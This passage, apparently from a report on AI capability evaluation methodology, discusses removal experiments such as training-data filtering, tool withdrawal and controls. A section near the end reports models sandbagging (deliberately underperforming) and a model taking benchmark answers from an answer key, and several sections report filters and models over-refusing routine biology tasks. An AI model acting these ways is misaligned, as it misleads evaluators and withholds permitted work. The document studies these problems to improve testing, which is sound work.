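OpenAI reported an apparently contrary finding about gpt-oss. It filtered the training data for hazardous material, reusing filters from an earlier model, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same data reduction that they had also trained to stop refusing. The two models score about the same on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the missing data mattered. It did about as well as expected from its general ability, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

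This is weak evidence that biology tasks don't require biology knowledge, because half the data can contain nearly all the facts. Suppose ten documents state a fact and a developer removes each with probability one half. The chance of losing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. A filter that independently catches 98% of such documents would remove all ten about 82% of the time. If OpenAI instead kept every document but showed it to the model half as often, no fact would have disappeared from the data.

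Halving the data resembles removing one of several port scanners. The finding supports the claim that gpt-oss didn't require the removed data, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if the model lacked the knowledge. The comparison also lacks a manipulation check, because Wallace and colleagues didn't identify any facts that gpt-oss had failed to learn.

Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini adds further uncertainty because they are separate products, and their training may differ in many ways besides data filtering. If gpt-oss is better in some other respect, that could hide a real loss in biology. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own unfiltered model.

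### Suppressed and absent knowledge

A model that fails a knowledge test may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but not use it. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model, so an agent in the withheld condition might use it under a different prompt or after a small change to its weights, and succeed at a task the evaluator expected it to fail.

Researchers can look for suppressed knowledge by training the model a little more and testing it again. The test is clearest when the added training text is unrelated to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly got better at the biology questions, but the filtered models did not. Unrelated articles couldn't have taught the models the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have had much of the knowledge all along.

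Retraining on relevant text is harder to interpret, because it can teach a model new facts as well as uncover old ones. The researchers also trained every model on the collection of biology papers that the test questions came from, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end.

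The filtered models provide a baseline for how fast a model learns the material when it starts without that knowledge. If another model recovers much faster when trained on the same text, it probably had the knowledge already.

Even then, a small improvement after retraining can come from better guessing rather than more knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the papers with false information and trained filtered models on the result, hoping to make the models even less capable, but their scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

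Whether knowledge counts as missing also depends on how much retraining is allowed. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that someone able to do 100 steps could easily do more. They expect suitable text to be harder to get, because the developers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. If a model's weights can be downloaded, an evaluator who claims that an agent requires the knowledge should state how much retraining the claim allows for, just as they should state the number of attempts.

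### Protein models that never saw a virus

Maiwald and colleagues (October 2026) studied how these results change with model size. They used protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as other language models learn to predict missing words. Biologists use these models to design and study proteins, and developers usually make the weights public.

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. At every size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from the families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the dataset). Another removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the broadest also removed other proteins that closely resemble them (4.77%). To save computing power, the researchers trained the largest model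 only on the full dataset and the versions produced by the two broadest filters.

They used three kinds of test, on both viral and non-viral proteins:

- filling in hidden amino acids
- ranking mutations by their effects, which the researchers scored by the correlation with laboratory measurements
- predicting which distant parts of a protein touch each other

Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins. The other losses appeared only in larger models. In the following table, the two columns of losses are for the filter that removed all viral proteins, and the last column is for the broadest filter. An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations.

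| Parameters | Loss in correlation for viral mutations | Loss in accuracy for viral contacts | Computation needed to regain the ability to fill in viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Not significant | No material loss | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | Not significant | 1.6 points | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 0.068 | 1.7 points | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | 2.8 points | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

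Big filtered models still did better than small ones on viral mutations, despite their larger losses. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation for viral mutations by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. For non-viral mutations, both gained about 0.23. The smaller models had little ability to lose on viral mutations, which is another floor effect. An evaluator who tested only the smaller models might have concluded that the task doesn't require viral training data.

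Maiwald and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which filtering also had a greater effect on larger language models, one with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and the other up to 5 billion. These results make the trend more believable, though all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

#### Which viruses the result applies to

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the largest model's drop in performance at filling in viral proteins. They were also the only family with a clearly established drop in the mutation tests, where the correlation fell by 0.342. Two other families showed almost no drop. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. The average over all viruses is therefore a poor guide to what the models require for any one family.

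At 650 million parameters, narrower filters that removed only some viral families mostly hurt performance on those families and had little effect on the rest. So the models seem to have depended on data from the particular family, and data from other viruses was a poor substitute. Broadening the filter from 0.11% to 4.77% of the dataset removed 42 times as many proteins but increased the loss by a factor of only about 1.6.

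#### How quickly the ability came back

When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, average performance returned to the unfiltered level at every model size. This training took at most about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the original training, and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

The filtered models had never seen the viral proteins, so they were learning about them from the retraining, not recovering suppressed knowledge. They probably learned so quickly because they already knew a lot about proteins in general. Fast recovery is therefore good evidence of suppression only if the retraining text doesn't contain the missing knowledge, or if the model recovers faster than one that never had it.

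The result is also consistent with the greater resistance of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Their retraining used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the original 550 billion, so it was proportionally up to eight times shorter. Their subjects and tests were also different.

Larger protein models needed more computation to recover, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle at much larger sizes. They found that larger models learned faster per step but had more to recover. However, the largest model may have needed no more data than the next largest, only more computation to process it. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, needed 14–24 exaFLOPs to recover, while the next largest, with 650 million, needed 4.1–4.6. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, and dividing its total by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9 exaFLOPs, a range that includes the smaller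 model's total.

The researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral mutations, and its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model's correlation was still 0.091 higher after the same training, so general knowledge of mutations can evidently replace only part of what the filter removed.

The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller effects. They also didn't test whether a filtered model could use viral proteins supplied at the time of the test, the way the language models used abstracts. They note that supplying proteins this way might make filtering less effective.

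### Collateral loss

Any of these methods can also damage other knowledge or skills, which can make the targeted knowledge look necessary when the agent may have failed for another reason. Suppose a developer filters documents about hacking out of the training data, and an agent built on the resulting model can no longer break into servers. The agent may have failed because it lacks attack techniques, or because the filter also removed so much about networks that the agent can't connect to the server properly.

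The usual check is to give both models general tests and tests of nearby subjects. General tests can reveal broad damage, such as a loss of reading ability or common sense. Tests of nearby subjects are better at detecting a filter that removes too much, because they cover the harmless material most likely to resemble the target. For the hacking filter, ordinary server administration would be a suitable nearby subject.

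| Invented result | Break-ins | Server administration | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Filtered model A | 10% | 68% | 80% |
| Filtered model B | 10% | 35% | 79% |

Model A's failures probably come from the missing knowledge about attacks. Model B also lost half its ability to administer servers, so its failures at break-ins could come from either that loss or the missing knowledge about attacks. An evaluator who looked only at the general tests would have missed this difference.

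O'Brien and colleagues used four general tests, which covered academic subjects, physical common sense, choosing plausible continuations of everyday situations, and predicting the last word of a passage. They split the academic test to measure high-school and college biology separately from the non-biology subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove.

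They found no apparent net loss outside biology. The strong filter lowered the score on the whole academic test from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weak filter left it at 44.8%. This fits how the filters work, since the classifier restored harmless science to the weakly filtered model's training data.

Oddly, the weak filter raised one of the general scores, for predicting the last word of a story passage, from 47.1% to 54.1%. Removing text about biological threats is unlikely to make a model better at this, so the change probably comes from the altered mix of documents or from chance differences between training runs. The 8-to-9-point fall in the multiple-choice biology test is only slightly larger than this 7-point rise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because all four combinations of filters that O'Brien and colleagues tried lowered both biology scores by at least 6 points.

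Maiwald and colleagues matched their controls more closely. To test how well the models predicted which parts of a protein touch, they paired 1,403 viral proteins with 1,403 non-viral ones of similar length and structure, so that viral proteins would not seem more affected merely because they were longer or harder to predict. In models with at least 650 million parameters, filtering slightly improved these predictions for the non-viral proteins. Error in filling in missing parts of non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats (a unit of prediction error), while the error for viral proteins rose by 0.161 nats at 650 million parameters with the broadest filter.

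Good scores on such tests can't rule out unintended loss of other abilities, because the tests cover only some of what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect. None of their tests involved planning over many steps or operating tools, and an agent needs to do both.

A more direct check is to put the missing facts in the model's prompt and see whether its performance recovers. In the open-book test, the filtered model answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one once it had the abstract, so it could still read and reason about the subject. An evaluator could do the same with an agent by repeating the task with the removed facts in the prompt. If the agent then succeeds as often as the unfiltered one, its earlier failures came from the missing facts. If it still fails, the removal may have damaged something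 else, or the agent may have needed more knowledge than the prompt contained.

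## When the removal also changes the agent or the task

A removal experiment relies on the two conditions differing only in the capability under study. Collateral loss violates this by damaging the agent's other abilities, but even when those abilities are intact, the conditions can differ in other ways. An agent without its tools may refuse less often, run out of time more often or face a task that nobody could complete. These problems can arise whatever the evaluator withholds. Some make a capability look more necessary than it is, and others hide that the agent needs it.

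### Refusals

*Same Biology, Different Scores* describes DISSECT, a set of nine biosecurity tasks for agents. It includes two matched pairs, one in molecular biology and one in reasoning about biosecurity. The two versions in each pair have the same scientific content, but only one requires the agent to run code. Some models scored near the top of the scale without code and near the bottom with it, and the models' ranking could differ between versions. An evaluator who used only the coding version might wrongly conclude that these models didn't know the biology.

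Some models failed because having a tool interface made them refuse, not because they lacked the ability. The refusals disappeared when the researchers removed the tools. With only two pairs of tasks, the researchers sensibly call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether it generalises.

Removing tools can therefore make an agent more willing to attempt a task but less able to complete it. The next table gives invented results for two agents, with 200 runs in each condition.

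| | Agent A, full access | Agent A, withheld | Agent B, full access | Agent B, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Successes | 60 | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Success rate with refusals as failures | 30% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Success rate among attempted runs | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A refuses some runs when it has the tool. If refusals count as failures, the tool adds only 5 percentage points to its success rate, although it doubles the rate among attempted runs. Agent B refuses some runs only when it lacks the tool, perhaps because it then has to write out a full attack program, which a safety filter blocks. Removing the tool seems to lower Agent B's success rate by 30 points, but the rate among attempted runs is the same with or without the tool.

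Real refusal rates are high enough to cause errors this large. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold, three times per task, on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

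Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, which can block a request before the model reasons about it. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react more to surface wording, such as "pathogen", than to the actual hazard. If so, deleting a description or renaming a tool could change how many runs the filter blocks.

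The system prompt can also greatly change how often a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. It also tested five of the models on 36 of those prompts with four other system prompts. Refusal rates varied across system prompts by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. An evaluator who removes a tool usually has to edit the system prompt that describes it, and this edit alone could change the refusal rate.

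Leaving refusals out of the score solves only part of the problem. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) excluded refusals when they scored eight models on three biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on designing DNA fragments for assembly, but it refused 58% of the samples. Counting those refusals as failures would lower its score to about 0.42, well below the 0.75 of Kimi K2.5, which refused only 1%. Opus might have scored anywhere from 0.42 to 1 if it had attempted every sample. Three models refused every sample of the most clearly hazardous task, so their results on it don't measure their ability.

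The tasks an agent attempts may also be easier than the ones it refuses. An evaluator can reduce this bias by comparing only tasks that the agent attempted in both conditions. A better solution is to use a version of the model trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Agents can leave questions unanswered for reasons other than safety. On the full set of 1,969 biomedical questions in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 failed to attempt 0.8% and GLM-5.1 failed to attempt 26.2%. On a harder set, the figures were 62% and 69%. Some of these agents may have given up. Weidener and colleagues cite earlier work that separates refusals about the limits of ability ("cannot") from refusals about policy ("should not"). An evaluator should count the two separately, because a "cannot" may be evidence that the agent requires the removed capability.

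### Measuring a different outcome in each condition

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared two models with and without tools in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger transfer to get around the limit. Each model received 50 prompts for each of five types of request. It ran every prompt three times: once without tools, once with tools in a bank that blocked forbidden transfers, and once with tools in a bank that let them through. This made 1,500 runs in total.

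With tools, Llama 3.1 made or attempted forbidden transfers in up to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request. Without tools, it had no way to make a transfer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the text-only condition tests only what the models write. On that measure, Llama complied every time, but Mistral 7B broke the rules in 2% to 18% of its answers to three types of request. The abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly without tools is therefore wrong.

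The experiment measures whether models follow rules rather than what they can do. A model that declines to transfer $2,000 may know how to do it, and a model that splits the payment in two hasn't gained a skill by breaking a rule. An evaluator who used violations to measure hazardous ability would conclude that the ability requires tools, but only because the models could not commit the violations without tools.

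Another of the paper's findings may have a similar problem. For one type of request, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs but completed them in only 41%. The paper presents this as evidence that blocking conceals many attempts. But the 82% seems to cover 100 runs, 50 in each tool condition. If Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 41 runs per condition, and the bank blocked all of them in one condition and none in the other, then 41 of the 100 runs would contain a completed transfer, and the completion rate would be half the attempt rate because of the design.

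In a break-in test, an evaluator would make this mistake by checking whether the agent with a command line stole a file, but asking an expert whether the text-only agent's plan would work. The difference between the two scores would include any leniency by the expert. The evaluator could instead ask both agents for a script, run each script once on a fresh copy of the server, and check whether it steals the file. Only the agent with a command line could test its script beforehand, so the comparison would show how much testing helps.

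### Tasks that nobody could complete

A removal can also take away something that any solution would need. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) replaced the names in several sets of biology questions with meaningless labels.

| What the prompt contains | Number of questions | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequences to analyse | 21 | 95.2% | 100% |
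| A name to look up in a database | 35 | 62.9% | 17.1% |
| A description of a research project | 50 | 66.0% | 12.0% |
| A name and a list of candidate genes | 147 | 74.2% | 8.2% |

Random guessing on the last set would score 9.3%. Without the names, the prompt contained almost nothing that could distinguish one gene from another, so an excellent geneticist would also have had to guess. The drop shows that the questions depend on names, but not whether the agent could work out the right gene from evidence, because it had almost none.

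Cutting the whole network in a hacking test also changes the task if it cuts off the target server. A less obvious case is a task that requires the agent to submit a file after losing the only tool that can create one. In both cases, residual success would be zero however skilled the agent was.

Liu and colleagues found a problem of this kind during testing. In one task, agents had to write a script for a laboratory robot, and they often looked for the manual of a DNA assembly kit. Their search tool couldn't retrieve it, although the human experts in the study could read it online. The researchers put a copy in the agents' environment. Without it, they might have attributed failures caused by the missing manual to a lack of skill.

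The remedy is a positive control, a check that the experiment can produce a success when it should. This could be a reference solution that uses only what remains after the removal, or a human expert who succeeds under the same restrictions. If nobody can find a solution, the evaluator may still be able to say that the capability is required, but that finding is about the task and would apply to any agent.

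A positive control can also test whether the agent responds to information in the prompt. In another experiment, Brilli and Georgila added a line that gave the correct answer 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96.2%. When the line was unrelated to the answer, accuracy was 47.9%. The agent clearly read and followed the line. But they caution that following one explicit line is easier than combining evidence from a long document, so this control can't show that the agent would notice subtler evidence.

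### What takes the missing item's place

Deleting something from a prompt also makes the prompt shorter and changes its format. Brilli and Georgila asked Claude Opus 5 to predict whether 286 drug programmes would advance beyond Phase II clinical trials. Each prompt named the drug's target gene and the disease, and included a dossier of genetic evidence. When the researchers deleted the dossier, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.6%.

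The agent was less accurate with a dossier than without one, even when the researchers supplied one from a different programme or scrambled the numbers in the original. The presence of a long block of figures, rather than misleading evidence, may therefore have lowered accuracy. The controls can't settle this, because the genetic evidence was barely predictive and so swapping it removed little information. The researchers recommend using a placebo to replace evidence known to be informative.

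The result of removing a tool can depend on how the evaluator disables it. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to use tools only when needed. They then forced the models to call a search tool on 200 questions the models could answer from memory, and changed what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Accuracy of the 7-billion model | Accuracy of the 3-billion model |
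|---|---|---|
| Normal search results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

These questions don't require search, yet breaking the search tool lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. An evaluator who disabled search by making it return garbage would overestimate how much the agent needs search. It is usually better to remove the tool and its description, or to return a clear message that it is unavailable.

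A sham removal can measure these side effects. The evaluator changes the agent about as much as in the real removal, but leaves it with the capability under study. For example, the evaluator could remove web search in one group of runs and a useless tool with a description of the same length in another. If the success rate is 40% with full access, 36% after the sham removal and 20% after the real one, then about 16 points of the 20-point drop come from losing search.

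### An agent designed for the missing capability

Developers usually tune an agent's prompts and scaffold with all its tools available, so an agent that loses a tool may fail only because nobody has adapted it to work without that tool. The capability then looks more necessary than it is.

Comparing a bare model with a complete agent creates a related problem. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) tested the biology model Biomni-R0 alone and then inside Biomni-A1, an agent with search and other tools. This is a reasonable way to measure the whole scaffold's effect, but it can't show what the tools contribute, because the prompts and control loop change too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and other records and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

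The best prompt also varies between agents. Liu and colleagues found that a prompt with detailed hints about the method helped earlier models, but later models did better with a simpler prompt. An agent may likewise need a different prompt after losing a tool.

Training can cause the same problem if a model learns to rely on a tool, but it doesn't have to. Kumar and colleagues tested their models without tools before and after the tool training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger model scored 91.6% before and 91.4% after, and the smaller one 85.3% and 85.6%. Scores on MMLU, a broad academic test, changed by no more than 0.3 points. The models had practised GSM8K problems with a calculator-like Python tool, so this is good evidence that they hadn't become dependent on it. But the training method discourages unnecessary tool use, so the result may not hold for a model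 trained to call a tool every time.

Poor elicitation with full access has the opposite effect. In *OpenBioRQ*, DeepSeek-V4 made no tool calls on 62% of the harder questions. Removing its tools could hardly affect those runs, so an evaluator might conclude that the tools don't matter when the agent simply hadn't used them.

#### When better prompts raise residual success from 5% to 25%

Suppose an agent breaks into 40% of test servers with web search and 5% without it. The evaluator then improves the agent's prompts for working without search, adding a list of the remaining tools and an instruction to read the server's own files for clues. In new runs without search, the agent succeeds 25% of the time.

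| | Original prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Residual success | 5% | 25% |
| Share of the full-access success rate lost | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts | 40% | 94% |

If the evaluator's threshold for success is 10%, the first result supports the claim that the agent requires search, and the second refutes it for the agent with new prompts. With the original prompts, cutting off search seems to stop seven out of eight successful attacks. But an attacker could make the same improvements, so a developer should expect cutting off search to stop only about three out of eight.

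The original agent did require search, because the prompts in its scaffold are part of the agent. But knowing this is not very useful, since anyone can edit a prompt. Evaluators who claim that an agent requires a capability should state how much effort they put into making it work without that capability.

The full-access agent's prompts should receive the same effort. If better prompts also raise its success rate from 40% to 50%, removing search halves the success rate, to 25%. Improving the prompts only for the agent without search would understate how much search helps.

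The evaluator also needs to choose prompts on one set of servers and measure success on another. Suppose the true success rate without search is 5%, and the evaluator tries 20 prompts, none of which changes that rate, with 20 runs each. There is about a 79% chance that the agent will succeed in 15% or more of the runs for at least one prompt. Reporting that prompt's score would make search look less necessary than it is.

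### Unequal time, tokens and context

An agent that has to replace a missing tool usually needs more steps, so it is more likely to reach a limit before it finishes. *Scientific Agents* (2026) stopped any run that reached a limit before answering and scored it zero. This rule is sensible for comparing agents within fixed limits, but in a removal experiment it gives the same score to agents that can't do the task and agents that are only too slow to finish it.

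For instance, if 200 runs without search produce 20 successes, 120 failures and 60 runs stopped by the limit, the residual success is 10% within that budget. It could have been as high as 40% if the stopped runs had continued. Any claim that the agent requires search therefore holds only for that budget.

Budgets with the same number of steps may not be equal in time or cost. A port scanner can do in one step what takes an agent five steps with its own script, and Claude Code produces longer output without its editing tools. The evaluator should match whichever resource would limit a real attacker, and report how the success rate changes as the budget grows.

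*Proof of Time* (2026) varies tool access, offline restrictions and the number of messages separately. With results for each combination, an evaluator can see whether allowing more messages compensates for a missing tool. If an agent without the tool matches the success rate of an agent with full access after twice as many messages, the tool saves effort but the task doesn't require it.

Removing search can also bias the result in the other direction. Search results take up some of the text an agent can process at once, so an agent without them has more room for its own reasoning, which may hide some of the benefit of search.

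Rules about forbidden behaviour can also affect the conditions unequally. *Scientific Agents* disqualified runs that tried to look up the original datasets online. That was appropriate there, since every agent had network access. But if an evaluator used the same rule to compare connected agents with offline ones, only the connected agents would have much opportunity to break it, and internet access would look less useful than it is. The evaluator should report disqualified runs separately, as with refusals.

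### Deliberate underperformance and recognised tests

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that it could lead developers to underestimate a model's ability to cause harm and release the model with too few safeguards. Sandbagging can also bias a removal experiment. If a model sandbags only when the capability is withheld, the capability looks more necessary than it is. If it sandbags only with full access, the capability looks less necessary than it is. If it sandbags equally in both conditions, the result may resemble a floor effect.

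Much of the evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers prompted models to aim for particular scores on MMLU, and models that were better at following instructions were more susceptible to these prompts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained some of five models to underperform on certain tests, and another team had to work out which models had been trained this way. These experiments show that models can hide abilities, but not how often they do so without being instructed or trained to. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier research in which some advanced models underperformed strategically on their own.

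A model that recognises a test can also score too high, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it got BrowseComp answers from the answer key. Cutting off the internet would have prevented this, so a removal experiment would have exaggerated how much the model needs the internet for honest research. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognising a test can lead to overestimates or underestimates, and that a model might behave badly in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

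Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 expressed awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such statements have little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. Evaluators therefore shouldn't discard every run in which the model mentions a test. It is more useful to check whether these runs are more common in one condition, since an isolated sandbox may look more artificial than one with a live connection.

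Multiple-choice tests can help detect sandbagging. A model that doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. It would get 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests it knows many answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same principle to detect patients who fake memory problems.

A model can underperform without scoring below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave 58% of its answers as option E or F. An unusual pattern of answer positions may therefore be a warning sign. Checking for below-chance scores or unusual answer positions doesn't work for a break-in test,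 where there are no answer options and guessing almost never succeeds.

*Propensities Please* (2026) instructed a model to covertly underperform on dangerous-capability evaluations, then gave it harmless tasks with and without a note describing them as part of such an evaluation. The method would also work for agents. An evaluator could leave out the instruction to underperform and add the note to half the runs in each condition of a removal experiment. If the note lowers success mainly when the capability is withheld, the success rate in that condition probably understates what the agent can do without the capability. But if the agent recognises the test even without the note, it may underperform equally in all the runs, and the comparison would not detect this.

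### Tasks that differ from the real hazard

A test task may require something that the real activity doesn't, even when the two conditions are sound. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agents can do most of their tasks by writing code. For designing DNA fragments, they asked the human experts to write a Python script too, though an expert would more naturally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. Removing Python could therefore make coding look necessary for designing DNA fragments, even though the test created much of that need.

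The real activity can also provide help that the test leaves out. In the robot task, the model o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a physical robot as well as a simulated one. A person loaded each script onto the physical robot and gave the model any error messages. All three physical experiments assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its scripts in simulation, although it had the software to do so. If so, the ability to check its own work would matter more in the simulated test than in a laboratory where a person passes on error messages.

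Three experiments are too few for a reliable success rate, and they used a standard procedure with a commercial kit. They still illustrate why a capability required in a test may not be required outside it. A test can also miss a requirement. A real break-in might require stealth, but a simulated one may not because nobody is watching.

An evaluator can partly address this by repeating the removal on versions of the task that allow different methods, such as one that asks for a script and one that accepts a finished design. If removing Python lowers success only on the version that asks for a script, the need for Python comes from the format. Where it is safe, a small trial in a realistic setting can show whether the test has left out an important obstacle or source of help.

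### Choosing controls

Few evaluators have the resources to run every control for every removal. When an agent fails without a capability, the first two controls to add are a positive control and renewed elicitation, because either can overturn a claim that the capability is required. Counting refusals separately takes almost no extra work if the evaluator has kept the transcripts. Sham removals are more important when the evaluator wants to know how much a capability helps.

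| Problem | Likely error | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses more often in one condition | Refusals with full access hide a requirement, and refusals in the withheld condition exaggerate it | Separate counts of provider blocks, model refusals and other missing answers, or a model trained not to refuse |
| The two conditions measure different outcomes | Either direction | The same outcome and scoring method in both |
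| Nobody could succeed in the withheld condition | The agent seems to lack skill | A positive control, such as a reference solution that uses only what remains |
| The removal changes the prompt's length or format, or leaves a broken tool | Either direction | A sham removal |
| The prompts, scaffold or training suit the missing capability | The capability looks too necessary | Renewed elicitation in both conditions, with final scores from new tasks |
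| The withheld agent runs out of time or steps | The capability looks too necessary | Matched budgets, results at several budget sizes and a count of stopped runs |
| The model underperforms or recognises the test | Either direction | Runs with and without a test label, and a comparison of transcripts between conditions |
| The test task differs from the real hazard | Either direction | A second task format and, where safe, a realistic trial |
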